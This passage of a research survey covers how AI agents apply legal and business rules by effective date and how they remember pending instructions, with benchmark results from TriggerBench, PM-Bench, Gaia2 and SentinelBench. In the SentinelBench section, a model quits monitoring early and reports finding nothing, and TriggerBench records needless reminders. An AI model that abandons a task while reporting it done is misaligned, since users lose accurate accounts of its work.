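A date filter also needs the right date from the case. In another of the German questions, an auditor negligently approves a company's false accounts on 10 March 2020, and the company later loses €1.2 million. In March 2020 the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, and a later version raised the cap to €1.5 million. The auditor's mistake is the event that decides which version applies, so the company can recover €1 million. If the loss came after the cap had risen, a filter that used the date of the loss would return the wrong version, and the company would appear able to recover the full €1.2 million. Finding the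 right date is easier in the German questions than in real files, because the question writers put it into the facts. As Huang and colleagues point out, filtering by date can't settle which event is decisive or whether an exception favours the new law.

### When an old status outlives the old rule

The version of a law in force on the relevant date can still give the wrong answer if a transitional provision preserves an older position. Bae tests this in LexTemporis, mainly by asking whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise when it filed its annual report. New size limits took effect on 1 January 2015, but a clause at the end of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A company above the new limits could therefore still count as a small or medium enterprise in March 2017.

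In Korea, the official consolidated version of a law prints such clauses after the main text and leaves them there even when they no longer have any effect. An agent could miss the clause when deciding a case from 2017 or wrongly apply it to a case from 2026.

Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its output with the status companies disclosed in 10,901 annual reports. When he added the transitional clause and a limit on repeated grace periods, agreement for 2015 to 2017 rose from 83–86% to 89–90%. Replacing all the size limits with those of 2025 changed only 3.5% of the decisions about size. In this area of law, applying the transitional clause is more important for an agent than tracking every change in the size limits.

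Bae then had four models write such programs from provisions he supplied. For companies that the clause covered in 2015, Claude Opus 5.5's programs matched the disclosures 93.5% of the time when its material included the clause, but only 34.8% of the time when it included the correct versions of three main provisions without the clause. Not all the other models depended on the clause in this way. Gemini 3.8 Flash often reached the same result by giving these companies an ordinary three-year grace period, which is the wrong legal basis. Bae's planned comparison found no set of provisions that was better for all four models.

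The clause also doesn't settle whether a company whose protected status ended in March 2018 could then claim the three-year grace period. Of the 189 reports where this matters, 130 contain disclosures that fit "no" and 59 contain disclosures that fit "yes". These are the companies' own judgments, and Bae found no court or ministry decision on the point. A lawyer who reviewed his reading also favoured "no" but recommended presenting both readings, which would be sensible for an agent too.

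Sometimes the current text is enough to decide a past case. German hospitals may perform certain operations only if they do a minimum number each year. The current rules still list the past minimums, such as 10 complex pancreatic operations for 2022 and 2023 and 15 for 2024. For the years when a minimum had changed, Gemini's programs scored the same whether Gemini had read the current rules or the historical ones. An agent that reads the whole current document may find the superseded rule there.

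### Tax amounts published the autumn before

The US tax authority usually publishes each year's inflation-adjusted amounts in the autumn before that year begins. It issued the 2022 amounts in November 2021 and the 2023 amounts in October 2022. Suppose a single person under 65 earned $60,000 in wages in 2022, had no other income, and asks an agent on 15 April 2023 to work out the 2022 tax before credits. The latest document on that day contains the amounts for 2023.

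| | 2022 amounts (correct) | 2023 amounts (latest document) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deduction | $12,950 | $13,850 |
| Taxable income | $47,050 | $46,150 |
| Taxed at 10% | $10,275 | $11,000 |
| Taxed at 12% | $31,500 | $33,725 |
| Taxed at 22% | $5,275 | $1,425 |
| Tax | $5,968.00 | $5,460.50 |

An agent that used the latest document would understate the tax by $507.50. Its arithmetic would look correct, and it would cite a genuine official document.

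Bae checked several ways of choosing the document for the tax years 2013 to 2023. Taking the latest one issued before the filing date was wrong in all 11 years. Matching the year in the document's number to the tax year was right in only two. Checking which tax years each document covers, and taking the latest if one had replaced another, was right every time.

An agent should first find the documents that cover the right year and only then prefer the most recent. For example, the tax authority published amounts for 2018 in autumn 2017, then replaced them in March 2018 after Congress changed the tax law at the end of 2017.

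A system that stores only one date for each document can't determine which version of a law governs a case. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) makes the same objection to legal search systems that use a single date stamp per provision. A single date causes no problems for most provisions, but it fails for those with a delayed start or retroactive effect.

### New law for old facts and law that has yet to start

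The latest-document shortcut can cause two different errors. On 15 April 2023, the 2023 amounts were in effect but didn't govern income from 2022, so an agent using them for that income would have applied a current rule to an earlier year. On 31 December 2022, the 2023 amounts didn't yet govern anyone's income, so an agent using them would have applied a pending rule. Both errors count as premature compliance, but TALD-Bench and the German questions about older law measure only the first.

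A model prone to the first error may not be prone to the second. By 2026 the Chinese Civil Code was both the newer law and, very likely, the more familiar one, so TALD-Bench can't show whether models chose it because it was newer or because it was more familiar. Models that default to the newest rule will tend to apply a pending rule too early, while models that default to the rule most familiar from training will tend to keep applying the old rule after the new one takes effect.

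There is some evidence for each explanation. The German questions about recent amendments support the familiarity explanation, because models without documents answered from the old law when the new one was missing from their training data. Nicolaysen looked for the same pattern in a second run with eight models. Outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after a model's training data ended. When he counted only the most recent differing value as outdated, the difference fell to 3.9 points and could have been due to chance.

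Prior and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests language models favour newer text. Researchers attached invented publication dates to passages without changing their content, and the models ranked passages higher when they had later dates. In Prior and colleagues' own study, models with web search did clearly better on facts from after October 2014 than on older ones, but the other set-ups showed no significant difference, and they call their evidence for a bias towards recent law mixed. That comparison is a weak test of the bias because every question needed a superseded version of the law, so a model that always applied current law would have done badly on both groups.

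An agent usually reads the pending rule in an announcement or a retrieved document, so the ranking experiment may be closer to its situation than tests of memory are, although ranking passages is a different task from deciding a case.

Almost no studies directly test how AI agents handle pending law. Cymbler and colleagues use the term "future-law leakage" for the error of answering a search about present law with a version that isn't yet in force. Their collection of French tax law would suit a test, since it includes provisions that take effect as late as 2031. However, their scored questions each concern a single past date, so they can't reveal the error.

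LexKairos comes a little closer to testing whether models distinguish future rules from rules in force. One sample question is whether China's Arbitration Law was in force on 25 July 1995. The correct answer is no, because the legislature passed the law in August 1994 but it didn't take effect until 1 September 1995. Li and colleagues don't report separate scores for laws that weren't yet in force and versions that no longer were. Even separate scores would only show whether a model answering in 2026 can recall a start date from thirty years ago, which is easier than not yet applying a rule that the user will soon need.

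Nicolaysen's main analysis excluded 23 questions dated 14 February 2027, four months after he collected the law. A test that used such questions would have to ask for the value under the law as enacted so far, because the legislature could still change the law before that date.

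## Remembering an instruction until its date or condition arrives

An agent may know exactly when a new rule starts and still fail to use it, because weeks of other work can come in between. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intention at a later time or when a later event occurs. *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* describes an experiment by Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel that much of the research follows. People work on a steady task, such as deciding whether strings of letters are real words, and must also remember, without a reminder, to press a different key when an animal word appears or when a certain time arrives.

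An intention tied to the animal word is event-based, while one tied to the set time is time-based. People usually do worse with time-based intentions in such experiments. For an agent, an instruction to send a notice on 15 December is time-based, while a rule that starts when a merger closes is event-based. The invented airline's $150 rule works more like an event-based instruction, even though it has a start date. The agent has nothing to do on 1 January itself, but whenever a claim arrives, it has to recognise whether the flight left on or after that date.

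*A Meta-Analysis and Critical Review of Prospective Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorder* explains that McDaniel and Einstein also require a delay before the action and another activity that the person has to interrupt. An agent that reads a notice in November and serves hundreds of customers before January meets both conditions.

### Four phases in an agent

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its design for an agent's memory on four phases from psychology: forming an intention, keeping it, starting it and carrying it out.

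| Phase | What an agent has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forming | Turn a message into an action with a date or condition | It stores "pay $150" without the departure date |
| Keeping | Hold the instruction in its context or memory store | A later search doesn't find the instruction |
| Starting | Recognise that the date or event has arrived | It reacts to a related event, or misses the right one |
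| Carrying out | Act, then record that it has acted | It acts twice, or acts after a cancellation |

The context is the text that a model receives each time it runs. An instruction in the context is available on every run, but the context has a limited length and usually ends with the conversation. A memory store is a file or database outside the model that the agent can write to and read later.

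People also need to remember that they have acted, so they don't repeat the action. *An investigation into prospective memory in children with developmental dyslexia* counts this as part of the last phase. An agent has to write down that it has acted, because a new conversation contains no trace of what it did in the old one.

A model does nothing between runs, so it can't notice unprompted, as a person might, that it is nearly three o'clock. Either other software has to start the model at the right time, or the agent has to keep checking the clock while it waits.

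### Forgetting an instruction that is still in view

Models sometimes fail to carry out an instruction that is still in their context. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) 90 prompts that each combined a task, usually writing, with a formatting instruction, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. The models followed 86% to 89% of these instructions. Mittal then added a second task to the same prompts: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, up to five maths problems or a news article to summarise. The study used over 8,000 prompts, and programs checked every answer.

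With the second task, compliance fell by 2% to 21% according to the paper's summary, though its detailed results show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of a reply. When Mittal added one maths problem, DeepSeek's compliance with instructions to finish on a set phrase fell by 50 points. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell. The figures for single types of instruction are rough, because each type had only six prompts.

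In one case, o4-mini had to finish a rap about Alexander the Great with "Peace!" and write nothing after it. It put "Peace!" at the end of the rap, then summarised a news article. The model retained the phrase but used it at the first point that looked like an ending.

Mittal suggests that a model can obey a ban with every word it writes, whereas an instruction to end with a set phrase matters only once, after hundreds of words about something else. An instruction with a start date is more like the second kind, since the model doesn't need to act on it until the date arrives. The comparison is loose, though, because each of Mittal's tests fits into a single reply.

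A different prompt format, which stated the instruction under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow it, raised compliance to at least 90%. But it also dropped the original task, so the model had one task instead of two. In another experiment, Mittal changed only the reminder, and the average gain was between 1.7 and 5.8 points. That experiment measures the reminder's effect more fairly, although most of its prompts combined several instructions.

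### Speaking up and staying silent

An agent that holds a pending instruction also has to recognise when the instruction no longer matters. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three-part conversations. First the user mentions a fact or rule (the "constraint"), for example that their cello is in the boot of a taxi. Several turns on other subjects follow. The trigger comes last. In this example, the user gets ready to leave the taxi, and the model should mention the cello without being asked.

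The benchmark has 1,265 such tasks, built from 488 scenarios. They cover objects and other changing states, times, rules, interrupted work and temporary changes to computer code. Every scenario has a clean version and an overloaded one, in which the user adds an unrelated request to the trigger, such as asking whether to buy the cello teacher flowers. Many also have a version in which the model should stay silent, for instance because the driver has already reminded the user. GPT-4o graded the answers, and on a sample of 104, its grades matched those of each of two human experts at least 93% of the time.

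| Model | Clean trigger | Overloaded trigger | Should stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.16% | 91.60% | 43.94% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.75% | 64.55% | 42.90% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.83% | 64.14% | 62.63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.36% | 36.68% | 76.82% |
| GPT-4o | 62.91% | 22.34% | 82.70% |

GPT-5.2 at high effort almost never missed a clean trigger, but it stayed silent in fewer than half of the cases where it should have. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models that give the most reminders may simply have learned to remind every time. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to have caused GPT-5.2's needless reminders, since it gave them about as often with reasoning switched off.

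The researchers' prompt may have contributed. Except in the coding tasks, it included the statement that a reminder "is better than letting the user forget". The researchers also tried stronger wording on a sample of 260 tasks. When they warned GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried a heavy penalty, its score on the silent cases rose from 41.7% to 55.0%, but its score on overloaded triggers fell from 92% to 57%. When they told GPT-4o to be extremely vigilant, it caught many more triggers, but its score on the silent cases fell from 88.3% to 53.3%. The wording changed how readily the models spoke without making them much better at telling the two situations apart.

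Some of the silent cases involve a conditional rule whose condition hasn't occurred. In one, a user must submit a report before leaving the office if the chief executive mentions a certain project at a meeting. The chief executive doesn't, so the model should not mention the report when the user packs up. GPT-4.1 was right in 78.2% of the silent cases about rules, a group that also includes spending limits and prerequisites. In the rest, it raised a rule that didn't require action. A needless reminder wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but an agent that made the same mistake with a refund rule could pay out money.

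TriggerBench's time-based tasks have no version in which the model should stay silent. In one task, a user says at 13:30 that some cell samples must go into a centrifuge in 45 minutes, then leaves for lunch at 14:08, and the model should remind them before they go. Zhang and colleagues left out a silent version because the user would have to say something like "I'll wait until 14:15", which gives away the answer. The benchmark can therefore detect a missed deadline, but it doesn't measure whether a model acts on an instruction before its date.

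### Long conversations, explicit requests and memory search

Zhang and colleagues lengthened the conversations from about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 40,000. GPT-4.1's score on clean triggers fell from 73.36% to 51.23%, while GPT-5.2 at high effort dropped only to 92.62%. The models may still have had the information. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the earlier fact, it answered at least 98% of the questions correctly even at 100,000 tokens, but its unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40%.

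Hard work between the constraint and the trigger had a similar effect. When a Qwen3 model had to solve a competition maths problem in that gap, it gave the reminder about 76% of the time after the shortest solutions and about 40% of the time after the longest.

In the tasks about times, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 58.7% of clean cases when the user only mentioned a commitment, and in 81.1% when the user also explicitly asked for a reminder. In the long conversations, the request raised its score from 25.9% to 58.0%. But requests also made it somewhat more likely to speak needlessly in the tasks about objects and other changing states, where its score on the silent cases fell from 82.4% to 73.2%.

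A manager who announces a rule should therefore tell the agent what to do and when. "From 1 January, pay $150 for flights departing from that day" is safer than a passing remark that compensation is going up.

Putting the instruction in a searchable memory store may not help, because the event that should trigger the action often has little in common with the instruction. In one conversation about photography, the user mentions an anniversary toast at 4:45 PM. Later, while sorting camera files, the user asks for the time, and it is 4:35. Three search-based memory systems retrieved earlier remarks about photography and missed the toast. A fourth system, modelled on the agent software Letta, keeps a short list of important facts in every prompt. The list included the toast, and the model mentioned it.

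GPT-4.1 scored 60.00% overall on the benchmark when it read the whole conversation, between 41% and 54% with the search-based systems, and 62.29% with the Letta-style system, whose list also led to more needless reminders. An agent should still keep pending instructions in a list that it reads on every run.

### A simulated week of changing plans

TriggerBench only requires the model to say something, while *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) requires an agent to choose actions at the right moment over a simulated week. *PM-Bench* adapts Virtual Week, a board-game-style test that psychologists use to study ageing and illness.

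The week has 80 steps. At each one, the agent reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity, and decides which tasks, if any, to carry out from a menu that also contains decoys. Some tasks are due at a set time and others after an event. The scene doesn't show the time, so the agent has to ask for it. It also has to check ten other sources, such as email and a bank balance, for events the scene doesn't mention.

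Let $H$ be the number of tasks the agent carries out at the right step, $W$ the number of wrong actions and $M$ the number of due tasks it doesn't choose at the right step. The main score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2H}{2H + W + M}.$$

An agent that does 60 of the 81 tasks on time and takes 20 wrong actions scores $120/161$, or about 75%. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and one that chooses everything at every step scores low.

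Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. A plain agent averaged 60.0%, an agent with a to-do list 62.8%, and an agent that could switch on regular prompts to check for news 65.1%. The paper's summary attributes the 65.1% to GPT-5.4, but that figure is the average of all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up.

The week includes eleven changes of plan: six tasks move to another time or event, three get a replacement instruction and two are cancelled. No set-up averaged more than 47.2% on the changed tasks that were still to be done, or more than 50.0% on tasks that the agent had been told about on an earlier day. The set-up that scored 47.2% prompted agents automatically every 30 minutes. It also led to 489 wrong actions across the eight models, compared with 178 when agents controlled the prompts themselves. In one run with automatic prompts, Qwen3-32B checked the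 clock at 11:00 and took a routine medicine, but missed a task that an earlier message had moved to 11:00.

PM-Bench penalises an agent for acting early, which makes it more relevant to future-dated rules than TriggerBench's time-based tasks. But its count of wrong actions also includes responses to decoys and tasks done far too late, so a test for premature compliance would need to count early actions separately. The tasks are also personal errands, each with one right moment, whereas a company rule applies to many cases after it starts.

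### Giving each instruction a status

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, store each instruction as a record with three fields: a trigger, an action and a status, which is pending, done or cancelled. They call this a typed intention store, because every record has the same fixed fields. At any moment, the actions that are due are

$$\{\text{action} : \text{status is pending and the trigger has occurred}\}.$$

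At each step, the agent creates records from new messages and revises existing records. A postponement changes the trigger, a replacement changes the action, and a cancellation changes the status. The agent then selects the pending records that might be due, checks any source it needs, such as email, and decides what to do. Ordinary code compares clock times and stores the changes, while the model, which needs no extra training, interprets messages and judges whether an event has occurred.

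PRO-MEMORY, the system that Bei and colleagues built, stores a goal, any condition for acting on it, whether it happens once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. It doesn't fix the exact action in advance. When something relevant happens, the model reads the linked messages and makes one of five judgments:

- **Act:** the present evidence justifies an action now.
- **Wait:** the goal is still pending, but it isn't time.
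- **Observe:** a fact is missing, and the agent can look it up.
- **Satisfied:** someone has already achieved the goal.
- **Invalidated:** someone has withdrawn it.

The system closes a one-time goal only after the agent has issued the action, so the goal stays pending if the agent proposes the action but never carries it out. A recurring goal stays open for the next occasion.

Both teams used PM-Bench. The table compares each system with the same model without a memory store, and gives false alarms per 100 steps.

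| System and model | Score without | Score with | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed store, DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 82.9% | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Typed store, Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 66.2% | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| PRO-MEMORY, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 76.0% | 22.5 | 10.0 |
| PRO-MEMORY, GPT-4o | 47.8% | 70.1% | 23.8 | 6.3 |

The gains are large, especially for Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device. Zhao and Wu write that small models with their store beat the best published result of 65.1%, but that figure is the average of eight models. Gemma's 66.2% is well below the 79.1% that GPT-5.4 reached in the original study. DeepSeek did worse with each of six ordinary memory systems (46.5% to 58.3%) than with none, which fits TriggerBench's finding that searching old notes is a poor way to remember an intention.

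Across five models, PRO-MEMORY averaged 73.2% and its strongest rival 69.5%. Part of that lead may be because, with both Claude models, PRO-MEMORY received feedback from the scoring program after each simulated day and its rivals didn't. In repeated runs on three models without this feedback, PRO-MEMORY led the strongest rival by an average of 1.94 points on PM-Bench.

When Bei and colleagues removed the links between a goal and its messages, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 8.45 points and its false alarms more than doubled. False alarms rose with both Claude models when the system no longer closed one-time goals after acting on them.

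The evidence on changed instructions is thin because both teams used the same simulated week, in which only nine tasks changed and still had to be done. With the typed store, DeepSeek missed two of these tasks instead of five, and Gemma missed seven instead of nine. Gemma's result shows that a good record format isn't enough if the model can't detect that a message changes an earlier instruction.

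### A notice postponed and then withdrawn

Suppose a manager at the invented airline wants an agent to tell passengers about the new compensation, then changes the plan twice.

| Date | Message or event | Record afterwards | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | "On 15 December, email everyone booked on a January flight" | 15 December, pending | Confirm the date |
| 8 December | "Hold that email until 20 December" | 20 December, pending | Confirm the new date |
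| 15 December | The original date arrives | 20 December, pending | Send nothing |
| 18 December | "We've decided not to send the passenger email" | Cancelled | Confirm the cancellation |
| 20 December | The postponed date arrives | Cancelled | Send nothing |

An agent that searches its old messages for today's date could act wrongly on both dates. On 15 December it would find the first message, which is an instruction to send the email. On 20 December it would find the postponement, which also seems to be an instruction to send the email. The withdrawal contains no date, so the search might miss it.

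People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call a commission error. Mello, Matos and Albuquerque (2024), in *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, study the version closest to this example, in which the experimenter cancels an intention before participants have had a chance to carry it out. *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* describes one theory, that the link between a cue and an action can be so strong that the cue still triggers the action after the intention is cancelled.

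Bei and colleagues describe a case in PM-Bench in which an agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time, but the task was later cancelled. Two of the memory systems compared with PRO-MEMORY found related notes and proposed the call too early, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation. PRO-MEMORY waited, then dropped the goal when the task was cancelled.

To record the postponement, the typed store replaces 15 December with 20 December, while PRO-MEMORY keeps the original request and links the later message to it. The difference would matter if the manager wrote on 9 December, "Ignore my last message." That withdraws the postponement, so the email is due on 15 December again, but the typed record no longer contains that date. With PRO-MEMORY, the model can still find it, though it has to work out the current due date from several messages each time. A safer record would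 have one field for the current due date and a separate history of changes.

The agent must also work out how much the manager has withdrawn. The message of 18 December cancels the email but not the compensation rule. If the agent marked everything about the new compensation as cancelled, it would still pay $100 for January flights, which is late compliance.

If the agent had already sent the email by mistake on 15 December, it should tell the manager on the 18th, because marking the record "cancelled" would hide the error. If it had set up an automatic job to send the email, it would also have to delete that job, or the email would go out on 20 December even with the record marked "cancelled".

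## Acting at the right time in scheduling and waiting tasks

An agent that still holds a pending instruction can't act on it until something starts the model. One task in Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), shows why this is difficult. The user asks the agent to message the colleagues they are meeting that day to ask who should order the cab, and to order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

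Let $t_0$ be the time when the agent sends the last message and $r$ the time of the first reply, which is infinitely late if nobody replies. The agent should book the cab three minutes after $t_0$, but only if

$$r > t_0 + 3\text{ min}.$$

The agent therefore has to notice both that a moment has arrived and that something hasn't happened.

### Four ways to start an agent later

A timer is a tool the agent calls to pause for a set time and then continue the same run. A scheduled job is a separate program that starts a new run at a stored time, even if the conversation has ended. A notification is an alert that software sends the model when an event occurs, such as a reply. Polling means that the agent repeatedly checks the inbox and the clock at intervals.

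With each method, the agent can book the cab too early, too late or twice. In these invented cases, the agent sends its messages at 12:00:00 unless the table gives another time.

| Method | Too early | Too late | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | The agent starts the timer before it sends the messages | The agent thinks for 20 seconds, then starts a three-minute timer | The confirmation gets lost, so the agent books again |
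| Scheduled job | The messages go out at 12:00:40, but the job runs at 12:03:00 | The scheduler runs jobs only every five minutes | The original run is still active and also books |
| Notification | An unrelated email wakes the agent at 12:01, and it books | Nobody replies, so nothing wakes the agent | Two emails start two runs, and both book |
| Repeated checking | The agent counts three checks as three minutes | The agent checks every two minutes, so it books at 12:04 | The next check also finds no reply |

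An agent told to book a cab if it hears nothing from a colleague can't rely on notifications alone, because it won't get one if she doesn't write. A timer alone can also fail. If she writes at 12:01 that she has booked a cab, an agent that wakes at 12:03 and doesn't read its messages will book another. A scheduled job can fail in the same way, and the new run also needs a written record of what the agent was waiting for.

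Combining the methods is safer. The agent waits until a reply arrives or three minutes pass, then rereads its messages just before booking. If every attempt carries the same reference number, the cab firm's system can ignore repeats.

### A clock that runs while the model thinks

*ARE* (2025) describes Agents Research Environments, the platform Gaia2 runs on. The platform simulates a smartphone with apps such as email, a calendar and a cab service. Events can occur at a fixed time, a set time after another event, or when a condition becomes true. The clock keeps running while the model thinks, so a model that thinks for four minutes after messaging the colleagues misses the time to book the cab.

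The agent can call one tool to pause for a set time or another to pause until the next notification. During a pause, the simulation jumps from event to event, so a task lasting hours can finish in minutes. Researchers choose which events produce notifications. At the lowest setting, only the user's messages do, so a colleague's reply wouldn't end the agent's pause. Gaia2 uses the medium setting, which includes emails, messages and calendar events.

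A program grades each run by comparing every action that changes something, such as sending a message or ordering a cab, with a correct sequence that people wrote in advance. Each timed action has to fall within a tolerance window. On 450 runs that people also graded, the program agreed with them 98% of the time. A run fails if the agent acts too early or too late, so the scores don't separate the two errors.

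Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking had the best score in the Time category, at 8.5%, followed by the same model without extended thinking at 8.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 7.3%. As GPT-5 reasoned more, its score fell on these tasks but rose on Execution, a category of long tasks without time limits.

| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
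| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then reran the Time tasks, counting the model's thinking as taking no time. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. So GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks only because it was slow. Some of the remaining failures had causes other than misjudging time, because the agent also had to find the right people and fill in the right details. Some tasks also needed several actions at almost the same moment, which an agent that makes one tool call at a time can't do.

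Delays in the simulator explain very little. *SCLATE* (2026) reports rerunning 25 Time and 25 Adaptability scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5 on Meta's original software and on two versions of a new scheduler. All three delivered every scheduled event, half within 0.9 seconds of the planned time and all within 2 seconds.

These scores come from old models. In June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still dated from 30 September 2025. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on part of Gaia2. With a simple agent design, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 21.9% on Time, Gemini 3 Flash 25.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 28.1%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 32 Time tasks, so one task would be worth about three percentage points.

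Feng and colleagues also tried systems in which one model divides the work among several others. In two systems that fixed the plan in advance, Time scores fell to between 0% and 6.3%. Their own system, which lets a helper model pause and ask for new instructions, scored 37.5% with Gemini 3 Flash, the best Time result in the study. Scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, appear to be missing, so current agents may be able to score higher.

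### Separating delay from judgement

Stopping the clock while the model thinks is a good way to separate the two causes. *GPTNT* (2026) does this in a bomb-defusal game that models play either with the clock running or with the game paused while they write.

A more detailed method comes from Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, who study agents that click and type on a screen. They record when the screen changes, when the agent sees the change, when its decision becomes final and when the application receives the action. This gives four kinds of failure, which the cab task can illustrate:

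- **Missed:** a colleague replies, then deletes the message before the agent looks.
- **Stale:** a reply is in the inbox, but the agent decides from an earlier reading.
- **Invalidated:** the agent chooses a cab, and another customer takes it before the booking arrives.
- **Late:** the booking arrives after the colleagues have left.

Chen and Wang compare a live task with a replay in which the agent sees the same changes at the same times, but its action stays valid until it responds. One agent succeeded in 96% of replays and 29% of live runs. A faster model would help close that gap, but changing the software around the model can also help. In a task where the agent had to click a moving balloon, updating the target's position just before the click raised success at higher balloon speeds from 0% to 100%, though the model took just as long to respond.

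Checking the time again also matters when a rule changes. Suppose a company bans a type of file transfer from midnight. An agent decides to send a file at 23:59:58, when this is still allowed, but the transfer starts at 00:00:03. If the ban covers transfers that start after midnight, the agent complies with the ban too late. To prevent this, the software has to check the time again as it starts the transfer.

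### Telling an agent how much time is left

An agent can also be quick enough to meet a deadline and still misuse the time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of agents 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job offer, including terms such as salary, holidays and start date. The simulation counted each message as taking the time needed to speak it at 150 words per minute, and both agents knew this.

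Some pairs of negotiating agents learned the total time only at the start, while others also saw the time remaining at every turn. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, 12 of 300 pairs (4%) reached a deal in the first group and 97 of 300 (32%) in the second. The offers were worth about the same in both groups, but agents that could see the remaining time had about six times higher odds of accepting an offer of equal value.

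The agents were able to make deals. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages, at least 98% of pairs agreed. The average message in the first group had 93 words and took 37 seconds to "speak", so even the shortest negotiation had room for about six messages, which would have been enough if the agents had paced themselves as they did under a message limit. The comparison isn't exact, because a long message uses up no more of a message limit than a short one.

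The researchers also tested other ways to help. The table shows the share of pairs that reached a deal when each agent had to estimate the remaining time itself. The other two columns come from runs made at the same time.

| Model | Own estimate | Total time only | Time remaining shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 35.7% | 1.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.7% | 43.3% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 16.3% | 35.3% |

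Repeating the original limit at every turn helped less than showing the time left. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a reminder that gave no figure, only that the deadline was approaching and that the model should "act with urgency", worked even better than a countdown. Part of the countdown's benefit may therefore come from making the agent hurry. Hurrying is useful near a deadline, but an agent that gets the same reminder with an hour left may accept a poor offer or act too early.

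The benefit of a countdown also varies by model, and was statistically significant in only five of ten configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal under a time limit, with or without a countdown, so its results are little evidence about its sense of time. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and ran out of time after a few turns. Its failures came mostly from delay, while GPT-5.1-chat-latest failed mostly because of how it used the time. The study has no human comparison.

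### Waiting for a page to change

Many instructions require an agent to do nothing for a long time. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using 100 tasks in ten simulated web applications. In one task, an agent has to watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches $500. In 20 of the tasks the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still waiting at the end.

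The researchers compared two tools. One pauses the agent for a time the agent chooses. The other takes a condition in words, such as "a new email to arrive", and a maximum wait. It reads the page once a second and calls a language model only when the text has changed. These are the results for GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, first with tasks of up to 10 minutes and then with the same tasks stretched to 40 minutes.

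| | Condition, 10 min | Pause, 10 min | Condition, 40 min | Pause, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 75% | 68% | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 52 s | 42 s | 55 s | 39 s |

With the pause tool, agents often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds, or not at all, so they made many checks that found nothing. In the 40-minute tasks, most of their failures came from giving up before the event. GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped monitoring and reported that it had found nothing, as if the user had asked for a single check. An agent that did this with a conditional rule would comply late, because it would no longer be watching when the condition occurred.

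However, GPT-5.4 did better with the pause tool in 10-minute tasks where it had to keep taking actions, such as opening each conversation to look for a file. It succeeded 60% of the time with the pause tool and 50% with the condition tool. The condition tool compares versions of a page, so it may miss changes that appear only after a click.

If an agent checks every $p$ seconds for an event that can happen at any moment, it notices the event after $p/2$ seconds on average and makes $3600/p$ checks an hour, so halving the delay doubles the number of checks. Checking more often can also disrupt other work. When Feng and colleagues had the coordinating model step in more often, results improved on Gaia2 tasks with changing requirements, but overall success could fall because the interruptions broke up the helpers' work.

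### Deciding when to act without a language model

Frequent checks take less computation if a smaller program does them. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for a desktop assistant that offers help without being asked. Their program links each event, such as an edit or a web visit, to the files, applications and pages involved. It uses these links to estimate the probability that the user needs help now, and calls the language model if that probability is at least 0.5.

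Liu and colleagues compared nine such triggers. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a trigger gives a higher score to a randomly chosen event where help is needed than to one where it isn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The second column shows how well each trigger separates events where the assistant must stay silent from the rest.

| Trigger | Help needed | Silence needed | Time per check |
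|---|---|---|---|
| Linked-events program | 0.738 | 0.639 | 11 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, yes or no | 0.668 | 0.504 | 40 ms |
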